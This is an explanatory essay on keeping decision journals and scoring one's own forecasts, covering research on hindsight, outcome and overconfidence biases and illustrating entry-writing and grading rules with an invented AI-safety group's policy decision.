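# Decision journals and scoring one's own strategic predictions

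## What a decision journal is and which errors it is meant to correct

A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, the reasons for it and the forecasts behind it. Its author writes the entry before knowing the outcome, leaves it unedited, and later compares the expectation with the result. Writers on management and investing recommend it for major decisions, to correct the errors people make when they judge their own past choices from memory. People wrongly remember having expected what happened, judge a choice by its outcome even when that was due to luck, and stay more confident than their results justify.

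*Keeping A Decision Journal*, a template from the education nonprofit Alliance for Decision Education, has the usual layout. On the day of the decision, the writer records the alternatives, the choice, the result they expect, and how sure they are of it as a percentage. Some months later, they add the outcome, any surprises, and what to do differently next time. In the longer *Decision Journal* from the website Farnam Street, the writer also explains why they rejected the alternatives, describes the range of possible outcomes, and notes the time of day and their physical and mental state.

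Such an entry has two parts, though many people keep only one. The first records the reasoning behind the decision. For example, a charity director who decides to open a second office might write that the local university will supply recruits and that the first office can spare a manager. The second part lists forecasts, each with a date, a probability or range, and a grading rule, which is the condition that will decide whether the forecast came true. The director might forecast a 70% chance that the new office employs at least five people on 30 June. This is also a strategic prediction, because her plan depends on it.

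On 30 June she can mark the forecast true or false. She can learn almost nothing about her judgement from one mark, since a good 70% forecast fails three times in ten. After fifty or so, she can start to check whether the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, a match that forecasters call calibration. The written reasons let her check whether a forecast came true for the reasons she gave, which she can't learn from a score. For example, the office may have its five people because a rival charity closed and its staff needed work, in which case the forecast was right but the reasoning behind it was wrong. She needs to record probabilities as well as reasons, because "a good chance of success" fits any outcome.

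### Where the practice came from

The decision journal comes from management and investment writing. In *Managing Oneself*, Peter Drucker (1999) told readers to write down what they expect whenever they make a key decision, and to compare the results nine or twelve months later. He called this feedback analysis. He claimed that an obscure German theologian invented it in the fourteenth century, that John Calvin and Ignatius of Loyola each took it up about 150 years later, and that the habit explains how the Calvinist church and the Jesuit order came to dominate Europe within thirty years. He cited no source and did not name the theologian, so this history is probably best treated as a story. He gave the length of his own experience with the method as 15 to 20 years in that article, but as 50 years in a passage that the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* reprints.

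Drucker wanted to find out what he was good at. He learned from the comparisons, to his surprise, that he had an intuitive understanding of engineers, accountants and other technical people, and that he did not get on so well with generalists. He put no probabilities in his entries, so nobody could compute a score from them.

Investors usually trace the idea of a decision journal to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. His advice survives second-hand. In Farnam Street's interview *Michael Mauboussin*, the investment strategist recalls asking Kahneman for the single thing that would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to go to a drugstore, buy "a very cheap notebook" and keep track of his decisions. Mauboussin then explains that you should write down what you expect, why you expect it and, optionally, how you feel. The Alliance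 for Decision Education attributes nearly the same explanation to Kahneman, but Faisal Hoque's *How To Map Out Your Decision-Making* also attributes it to Mauboussin, speaking to the Motley Fool. So Kahneman seems to have suggested the notebook, but the instructions for filling it in are more likely Mauboussin's.

Scoring has a separate origin in meteorology. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed judging probability forecasts by the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later applied scoring to politics, collecting experts' forecasts for about two decades. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams competed to forecast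 world events. People who score the predictions in their decision journals have less feedback to work with than weather forecasters, who get hundreds of clear answers a year, most of them by the next day. Someone deciding whether to open an office gets only one answer, and it comes late.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember having expected an outcome once it is known. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature that already ran to more than 800 papers, sorts the bias into three levels. The simplest is memory distortion, in which a person misremembers an earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict ("I knew it would happen").

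A journal deals with memory distortion directly by recording the writer's original estimate, such as 40%. It does less to correct the other two, since a person can read the 40%, still conclude that events could have gone no other way, and blame themselves or a colleague for not foreseeing the outcome.

The classic experiment on memory for one's own forecasts used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip and asked for the probability of each. The possible outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to recall their original probabilities and reconstruct any they had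 forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had occurred. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had said 50% would remember about 73% if they thought the event had happened and about 39% if they thought it had not. The effect was weaker for events they thought had not occurred. Only 57% of students remembered giving lower probabilities to these than they really had, which is close to what chance would give. The bias appeared to become more common with time. For events that students thought had occurred, 67% of students showed it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although with groups this small the difference is only borderline significant.

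The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that 10% of the events students had called impossible took place, as far as they knew. When the students later recalled their forecasts, most of these surprises disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth described how such memory errors can hinder learning. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. They resolve to prepare for 50% events in future, so the next 30% event catches them unprepared again. They should have learned that their information was poor and that they should expect to be surprised fairly often.

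Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards the known outcomes about as much as those of the students who had made forecasts. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to guess these students' earlier views from their classmates' answers. But it gives no sign that stating a prediction protects the memory of it, so the writer of a journal has to go back and read the entry.

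The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence did not think professionals would do better than these students, who were forecasting events in which they had no part. In a book for intelligence analysts, it described the experiment, which it said had 119 subjects, and judged that the result matched the experience of analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

Learning from outcomes is still legitimate, but Roese and Vohs distinguish proper from improper uses of that knowledge by their purpose. A doctor who finds a tumour on a new X-ray should use that knowledge to plan the treatment, but not to judge what a colleague ought to have seen on an older film.

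### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested it on 20 undergraduates with a set of short medical cases. In one case, a man of 55 had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read two versions of the case, well apart from each other, one in which the operation succeeds and one in which the man dies.

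The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's choice averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both cases. Across all the matched cases, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. Many students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the gap.

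Twenty students is a very small sample, so the replication matters. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) presented the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between the success and failure versions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

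Hindsight bias changes how likely a person thinks an event was. Outcome bias occurs even when the person can see the probability, as with the 8%, so a journal that records only percentages would do little to correct it. A reviewer also needs the reasons for the decision and the alternatives, so that they can judge something other than the result.

Baron and Hershey give two reasons why outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision. First, if an evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad choice. Second, over a run of similar decisions, people learn the probabilities from the results. A journal weakens the first reason because the entry shows what its author knew at the time. Scoring relies on the second, using outcomes from many forecasts so that luck has a chance to even out.

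### Overconfidence, and why memory cannot replace a record

Overconfidence is being more certain than the record supports. Walters and Fernbach distinguish three forms in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (2021). Overprecision is trusting too much in the exactness of an estimate, as when a director expects between 40 and 50 applicants and gets 90. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, as when she plans to finish a project in March and finishes in September. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one does better than others.

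Overconfidence can persist even when people regularly receive clear feedback. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. The company ranked the managers against each other every quarter and paid them by rank, with a median bonus of about 22% of base salary for the quarter. Each manager received a table with the complete ranking and discussed the results with a senior manager.

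Late in 2015 the researchers asked about 230 of these managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would land in that quarter, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. A third of them predicted the top fifth. Since a reasonable manager can have a bad quarter, Huffman and colleagues tested for overconfidence by comparing each prediction with a statistical model's forecast based on the manager's past results. By that standard, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident, and managers with long experience did no better than the others.

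The researchers then asked the managers to recall their rank for the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months before, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Managers who had finished at the very top remembered accurately, but the rest made substantial errors, strongly skewed towards ranks better than their actual ones. If this were ordinary forgetting, the best performers would also have remembered doing worse than they did. The managers who remembered doing better than they had were also particularly likely to make overconfident predictions.

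The link is a correlation. Huffman and colleagues read it as support for the theory of motivated beliefs, in which people distort their memories because confidence feels good or helps them work harder, but they do not rule out other causes. They also found that the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others. These managers did tend to hire fewer assistant managers, and they gave employees less discretion in an experiment on delegation. So overconfidence may do little harm in someone whose main task is to run a store well. It seems more dangerous in someone who has to choose between plans, because the choice depends on the forecast.

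Walters and Fernbach found the same kind of memory in private investors and then tested whether records help. In one study, 144 people recalled their ten most consequential trades of early 2020 and then checked their statements. They remembered an average return of 29.6%, but the actual average was 21.6%. The gap arose partly because they remembered individual trades as better than they had been, and partly because they forgot more of their losing trades (39.7%) than their winning ones (29.9%). Both tendencies were associated with higher expectations of beating the market.

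In a further study of 366 investors, Walters and Fernbach randomly assigned some to look up the returns on their two most consequential stocks of the previous year, and the others to look up only which sectors they had invested in. Everyone then forecast how far they would beat the market over the next twelve months. Those who had looked up their returns forecast 5.8 percentage points on average, against 9.2 for the others. They also wanted to trade less, 13.2 times a month against 16.4. This is the most direct evidence here that consulting a record lowers confidence. But looking up returns removed less than half of the excess optimism, and the investors gave their forecasts in the same sitting, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasts. Looking up the returns may also have worked by making the investors think less of themselves. A separate literature examines the larger question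 of whether repeated feedback cures overconfidence.

The store managers' ranks were available in a table and the investors' returns in their statements, but these records did not help people who answered from memory. Looking at old results probably won't fix every form of overconfidence, either. Walters and Fernbach doubt that flattering memories have much to do with ranges that are too narrow. To detect overly narrow ranges, a person has to write ranges down and count how often the true value falls outside them.

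### The problem in AI safety strategy

People who lead AI safety organisations, which try to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, get much poorer feedback than store managers do. Some of them believe that little time remains to act, and this pushes them to make large choices quickly, such as putting most of a budget into one line of research or publicly endorsing a bill. The results may take years to arrive and may still be ambiguous. If the bill passes and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure that the law made the difference. The store managers misremembered a plain number they had seen two months earlier, so a director whose results are open to interpretation has far more room to misremember them in a flattering way. Urgency also gives leaders a reason to skip the journal, since entries take time to write. But the belief that time is short is itself a strategic prediction,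 often the one on which the rest of the plan depends, and they can give it a date, a probability and a grading rule like any other.

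## Writing the entry when the decision is made

A director who forecasts that little time is left also has to record the decisions that rest on that forecast. A fixed set of fields makes it harder for her to leave out the awkward parts. Farnam Street's template has eight fields to fill in before acting, and its printed form (Farnam Street, 2022) adds a review date six months later. The template works for most strategic decisions with three more fields.

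### What each field makes possible at review

The writer first describes the context, the problem, the variables that will govern the result and the complications. A reviewer can then tell whether a plan failed because the situation changed or because the writer misread it from the start. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a guide for software teams, limits this part to neutral facts. An entry that follows this rule would include "The government will publish a draft bill in spring" and leave out "we have a historic opportunity."

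The entry next lists the rejected options and the reason for rejecting each, so that a reviewer can compare the result with what else the group could have done, not only with what it hoped for. Memory is a poor substitute for this record, according to *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017), a review of experiments on choice. For example, a person who buys a house with a hole in the roof may later remember that the other house had the hole. The evidence for this kind of error is strong, at least when researchers test people's memory by showing them the features again. It is much weaker for other distortions, such as forgetting the chosen option's faults.

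Farnam Street's template puts the reasoning and the expected result in the same field. Strategic entries probably need a separate list of the main reasons, with those essential to the decision marked. The reviewer can then check each reason against events and see which errors matter most. Farnam Street warns that vague terms give the writer "wiggle room", so "two officials asked us for advice in October" is better than "there is growing interest".

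The writer describes a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and puts numbers on whatever they can count. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people were less overconfident when they estimated the low and high ends of a range separately. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then stated how sure they were that the range contained the true value. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the result: ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in previous studies. The order of the questions seems to matter little. Mandel and colleagues had some people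 give the best guess first and others give it last, and found no significant difference in accuracy in eight of nine comparisons.

The writer has to record probabilities on the day of the decision because later memory can err in either direction. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that, a week after the 2024 US presidential election, Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about the result than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. Hindsight bias would have produced the opposite pattern. So a reviewer can't recover an old forecast by adjusting the remembered one by a standard amount for hindsight bias.

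Filling in the field for physical and mental state may help even before the review. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, put people in a good mood with an unexpected gift, which made them overconfident on an unrelated task. Others who received the gift also answered questions about their current mood, and their judgements were well calibrated. The experiment did not cover anxiety about AI, so the same method may not work there.

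Tiredness is harder to interpret. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked lost sleep to riskier decisions. But *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant to two nights of experimental sleep restriction* reports an experiment that found no such change. So one entry marked "tired" proves little, although after several years a reviewer could compare the tired entries with the rested ones. The reviewer could not do this from memory, because people reconstruct past feelings partly from how they now see the event, as *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* explains. Farnam Street's printed form has eleven boxes to tick, from "energized" to "angry". None of them covers feeling rushed, so a group worried about urgency would need to add one.

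Six months is a sensible default for the review date, but many strategic results take longer. Setting one early date to check for warning signs and a later one for each major result works better. A group that sets no dates will tend to review only its big successes and failures, and so learn from an unrepresentative sample of its decisions.

### Three fields to add for strategic work

The first addition to the entry is a note of what would change the decision. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. In this method, an assumption is important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan. Each vulnerable assumption has a signpost, which is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. The method also includes hedging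 actions to prepare the organisation for that failure. A journal writer can record the important assumptions, signposts and hedging actions in two or three lines.

Organisations often put off naming the signs that would show a strategy is failing. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, partly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explained the charity's reasons, the work it would give up and why some people might disagree. The charity planned to identify the signs of failure later. A reader called untanglerfish asked it to commit to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a specific sum, or if models had not reached a specific benchmark by 2030. Once the sum and benchmark were filled in, that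 commitment would be a good entry for this field.

Writers should also record what they would lose by waiting a month, and what they might learn in that time. A reviewer can then check whether the deadline was real and the hurry justified. If a group records eight deadlines and six pass without consequence, its leaders have been overestimating the harm of delay.

Finally, the entry needs to record who disagreed and how strongly. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did part of this when it explained its 2023 shift from research towards policy and communications. In a footnote, a colleague disagreed with the choice, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. MIRI also published a poll in which its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. It gave no probability for the policy work, saying only that such efforts "seem very unlikely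 to save us" but that other plans seemed even less likely to succeed. A dissenter's probabilities are more useful to a reviewer than a note that someone disagreed, because the group can later score those probabilities alongside the leader's.

### Choosing, locking and sharing entries

The Alliance for Decision Education advises people to record only decisions that give them pause and carry consequences, since recording everything becomes tedious. An organisation needs a stricter rule, set in advance, because its director may otherwise skip the decisions she would find hardest to defend. A small group might require an entry for any choice that commits two or more people, or a tenth of the budget, for at least three months. The rule should also cover decisions to carry on as before, which are easy to make without noticing. Entries should be short. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide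 on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends a single page, with links to any supporting material.

Each person should write down their probabilities before the group talks. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested a similar procedure in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They asked 76 people to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Participants made private estimates, discussed them in randomly assigned groups, and then revised their own in private. Of the 44 who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averaged ranges were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after, a gain of about one question per group. Everyone took part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may come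 from thinking twice rather than from hearing other people's views.

Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy to any important degree, which is a reason to collect estimates from junior staff too. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure. A journal that names dissenters can't offer full anonymity, but a group can keep all the numbers hidden until everyone has submitted theirs.

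Software teams have good rules for preventing later changes to a decision record. They number their records in sequence and never reuse a number, so a missing entry is obvious. They keep a reversed decision on file with the label "superseded". According to Fowler's site, nobody should reopen a record once the team has accepted it. Anyone who changes their mind writes a new entry that links to the old one, and results go in a separate, dated section. Many software teams keep their records in a system that logs every change, but an administrator can sometimes rewrite the log. Emailing a copy to a board member on the day of the decision is simpler and safer.

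Sharing an entry makes it harder to edit quietly and lets colleagues object while there is still time, but it also makes people less candid. The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making* points out that few organisations record their decisions, and that few people would write down that they did something because the boss said so. Publishing entries makes candour even harder, because a director campaigning for a bill would find it hard to say publicly that she gives it a 30% chance. A reasonable compromise is to share the full entry with staff and one outsider, keep personal details in a private note, and, if publishing at all, publish an edited version after the review.

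### An invented entry

In a hypothetical example, the leaders of a twelve-person AI safety group expect AI research to be largely automated within two years and decide to move half the staff from research to a policy campaign.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14. Monday 30 November 2026, 5.40 pm. Written by the director. |
| Decision | On 4 January 2027, six of our twelve staff leave our two-year research programme on monitoring AI agents. They will campaign for one year for a law that makes AI companies let outside testers examine the models they use internally. |
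| Situation | The government plans to publish a draft AI bill in spring 2027 and introduce it in the autumn. Its consultation closes on 29 January. The research programme ends in December 2028. One of us has worked in policy. |
| Options rejected | Keep everyone on research: the results may come too late. Move everyone: we lose the research if the campaign fails. Move two people and pay an experienced policy group: cheaper, but that group can't start until April. |
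| Main reasons | (1) I expect AI to do most AI research within two years. If I didn't, I would move nobody. (2) I know of no other bill planned before then. (3) Two officials asked us for advice in October. |
| Range of outcomes | Bad: the ministry ignores us and researchers leave. Middling: the bill makes testing voluntary. Good: it makes testing compulsory. Resignations by 31 December 2027: lowest 0, highest 4, best guess 1; I am 80% sure of this range. |
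| Probabilities | AI does most of the research at a leading AI company by 30 November 2028: 65%. The government introduces a bill with compulsory outside testing by 31 December 2027: 30% (24% without our campaign). The remaining researchers publish their monitoring method by the same date: 50%. Full list of ten forecasts and grading rules attached. |
| What would change the decision | No draft bill by 30 June 2027: four people return to research. Median staff forecast of automation by November 2028 falls below 30%: all six return. One researcher keeps the code and data ready for them. |
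| Cost of waiting a month | Half of our 60 days to prepare for the consultation. We would learn the results of our pilot study, due on 18 December, and whether our main funder objects. |
| Who disagreed | Private forecasts of automation ran from 15% to 90%, with a median of 50%. The head of research is strongly opposed: she gives automation 20% and the bill 10%, and would move nobody. Two others would move only two people. Nine of us agree. |
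| State | Tired, anxious, rushed. Slept five hours. A company released a much stronger model on Friday, and we spent the first hour of the meeting on it. |
| Review dates | 31 May 2027 (early signs), 10 January 2028 (campaign), 30 November 2028 (automation). |

The entry is useful even on the day it is written. A colleague who reads it can ask why the group won't wait 18 days for its own pilot results, especially after a meeting that began with an hour of alarming news. They can also see that the director expects half the staff to raise the bill's chances by six percentage points. Nobody will be able to score her 24% estimate of the bill's chances without the campaign, because the campaign will have happened, but the figure shows how much influence she was claiming.

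### The same entry written badly

This version is invented too:

> AI is moving incredibly fast, so we have decided to get serious about policy. The team is excited, and we have a good chance of making a real difference at a critical moment. We will keep things under review.
>
> *Added in March:* The research programme was also running into problems, and a policy presence will help us raise money.

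Suppose the government introduces a bill with voluntary testing, and two researchers resign. The director can call this a real difference, and nothing in the entry lets the reviewer dispute it. If people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2028, the belief behind the decision will have been wrong, but no forecast in the entry will have failed. The entry also doesn't mention the option of paying the experienced policy group, so the reviewer can't ask whether that would have worked as well.

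The reasons added in March can mislead the reviewer, who can't tell whether problems with the research led to the campaign or whether the research came to look worse once the group had turned away from it. The director may be sincere. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped the picture a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and many people then explained why they had chosen the rejected picture. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on psychologists' earlier interpretation that people had not noticed the swap. Participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they reported nothing, which suggests that many had noticed but not mentioned it. Whether or not they noticed, people readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, so a plausible explanation written in March is weak evidence of the group's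 reasons in November.

The record also omits the head of research and her doubts. If the campaign fails, several colleagues may remember sharing those doubts, and the group won't be able to tell whose forecasts deserved more weight.

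## Turning a strategy into forecasts that can be graded

The director in the invented case expects six campaigners to get a law passed within a year. If she forecasts only whether the law will pass, she will have one grade at the end and little idea where the plan went wrong. She can learn more by splitting the plan into steps and forecasting each one.

### Breaking the plan into links

She writes the plan as a chain in which each step should bring about the next:

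- If six people leave research in January, we can answer the government's consultation on time and publish draft legal clauses by the end of March.
- If we publish clauses, legislators will ask us to explain them.
- If legislators and officials like the idea, the draft AI bill will make outside testing compulsory.
- If the draft does that, the government will introduce a bill with the same requirement by the end of the year.
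- If the bill becomes law, testers will find dangerous behaviour in AI models before it does harm.

Writing out the chain exposes gaps. The last link assumes testers will know what to look for, which is close to what the six people were researching before they left.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives an estimate of how likely the whole chain is. Suppose the director gives an 80% chance that the government publishes a draft by June, 60% that a published draft makes testing compulsory, and 60% that a requirement in the draft survives into the bill. Multiplying these gives about 29%. She adds one point for the chance that the requirement gets in some other way, so her overall forecast is only 30%, even though she thinks each step is more likely than not.

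Some evidence suggests that splitting a question into subquestions improves forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system forecast 500 questions about world events, with and without first researching three to five subquestions for each. The subquestions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small and could be luck, and the system did the extra research two days later, so it may have had slightly fresher news.

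### Choosing which links to forecast

Few people will grade every link in a long chain. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) describes a good subquestion as one that is specific, has a checkable answer, and would shift beliefs about the main question. In its example, the main question is whether the US will have a recession in the next two years. A good subquestion is whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing within six months. Asking whether the Democrats will win the House is less direct, and asking whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is too vague to use.

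They measure the shift in beliefs as value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that an answer should remove on average. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a probability *p* it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. If the answer to the subquestion is yes with probability *q*, and the forecaster would then move from *p* to *p*₁, or to *p*₀ after a no, the value of information is

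H(*p*) − *q* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀).

The director can apply this to her 30% forecast for the bill, which has an entropy of 0.88. She could ask whether a draft by June will make testing compulsory, and she puts the chance at 48% (80% of 60%). If it does, her forecast will rise to 60% and its entropy will rise slightly, to 0.97. If it doesn't, her forecast will fall to about 2%, with an entropy of 0.16. The average entropy, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.55, so she can expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.33. She might also ask whether a newspaper will print an article by the group, which would please everyone in the office. She is 90% sure that one will, and her forecast for the bill would move to 31% if it did and 21% if it didn't. That answer would reduce her uncertainty by less than 0.01 on average.

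Good subquestions seem to be hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to write subquestions for 293 questions on a betting site, then measured how far the betting odds moved when the answers to the subquestions came in. Even the best models, from early 2026, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random moments.

Value of information concerns what the director would learn about her goal, so she also needs to ask whether an answer would change what she does. The answer about the missing draft bill would, because her entry already commits her to sending four people back to research if there is no draft by 30 June. Worries are another good source of forecasts. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invites its staff to attach predictions to their grant proposals. On the form, which Prieto (2022) reproduces in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*,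 the funder suggests that they scan the proposal for "expectations or worries you could make predictions about". The average number of predictions per proposal ranges from three to eight across the funder's programmes, which a small group could manage too.

### Writing the grading rule

A study from the same funder illustrates what happens without grading rules. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past studies, collected old forecasts, and commissioned new research to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of it.

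Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means access for thousands of people, millions or billions. Another from 1964 was that there would be "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. However, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to grade.

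Some precisely worded forecasts were still hard to grade. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. When researchers checked, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Most of the forecasts also had no probabilities, so nobody could check the forecasters' calibration. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

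A director writing about next year can make the same mistakes as someone writing in 1964 about 1991. Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to thousands of public questions, covers most of them in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines recommend defining every important term, naming a source that will still exist on the due date, and deciding in advance how to handle borderline cases and what to do if the source disappears. They also recommend Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" may not pass, because countries now fight without declaring war.

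For her forecast that the government will introduce a bill with compulsory outside testing by 31 December 2027, the director might write this rule:

> This forecast is true if, on 31 December 2027, the legislature's official list of bills includes a government bill whose text penalises AI companies that refuse to let outside testers examine models the companies use internally. An outside tester is one the company neither employs nor owns. A bill that only lets a minister impose such a penalty later does not count. If the list is offline, the official printed record replaces it. A named board member decides any dispute.

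The sentence about the minister is probably the most valuable, since governments often write laws that way and the director would be tempted to count such a bill as a win. Having a board member settle disputes follows the practice of Metaculus, which does not let people grade their own questions. It is also easier to appoint a judge at the start than after an argument has begun. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to decide.

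Some forecasts will still end without a grade. Bosse and colleagues put the share at about 8% of questions on Metaculus. In a sample of 100 of their own AI-written questions, a human checker found three that nobody could grade, all because data were missing, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection. Questions about obscure events are also hard to grade, because an event can happen without being reported. A rule can settle these by counting an event as false if it is missing from the named source.

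### Starting from a base rate

Once the event is defined, the director has to choose a probability. People who do well in forecasting tournaments tend to begin with a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the case at hand. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* phrases the base-rate question as "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" Superforecasters are the people with the best records in Tetlock's tournaments.

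Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, illustrate what psychologists call the inside and outside views with a 2019 question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster took the inside view and tried to work out what Kim Jong Un was thinking, writing that he goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The outside view at least gives the forecaster a number to start from.

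Karvetski and colleagues then trained a program to spot comparisons with past cases in forecasters' written explanations. Forecasters who made more of these comparisons were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32 in the 2010–15 tournament and 0.18 among online workers in 2019. These correlations are modest, and the habit may partly be a sign of a careful forecaster rather than a cause of accuracy. For one year, they could also compare the program's results with a box that forecasters ticked to say they had used a comparison. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, against 0.33 for the program's measure. A journal should therefore probably have space for describing the past cases rather than a box to tick.

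Base rates are often lower than planners would like. According to Bosse and colleagues, only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to yes. The share was 29% in their own set, but the AI models they tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. They also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced intention within three months almost always resolved to no. This matters for campaigns that depend on a government timetable.

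Suppose the director looks up the ministry's last ten promised draft bills and finds that seven appeared no more than a month late. She starts from 70% for a draft by 30 June and raises it to 80% because the consultation already has a closing date. She should write down both numbers so that at the review she can compare her forecasts with the base rates. If the base rates did better, she should adjust less. Muehlhauser could rarely make this comparison because the old forecasts had no simple baseline.

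Her forecast that AI will do most AI research within two years has no obvious base rate. She could extend the trend in tests of AI agents, or count how often predictions that machines would take over a profession within two years have come true. The first method will probably give a much higher probability. Choosing only the one that suits the plan would bias her forecast, so she should record both results and explain how she weighed them.

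### Conditional forecasts and the option not taken

Several links in the chain are conditional, and a conditional forecast can be graded only if its condition is met. If the government publishes no draft, the director can't grade her forecast about what the draft contains, so she marks it void. Void forecasts should stay on the list, or a reviewer might suspect that she deleted forecasts that had turned out wrong.

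An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead, because it does not measure what an action causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death only slightly, if at all. Forecasts about campaigns have the same problem. If groups tend to campaign when officials already seem friendly, laws will often follow campaigns even when the campaigns achieved nothing.

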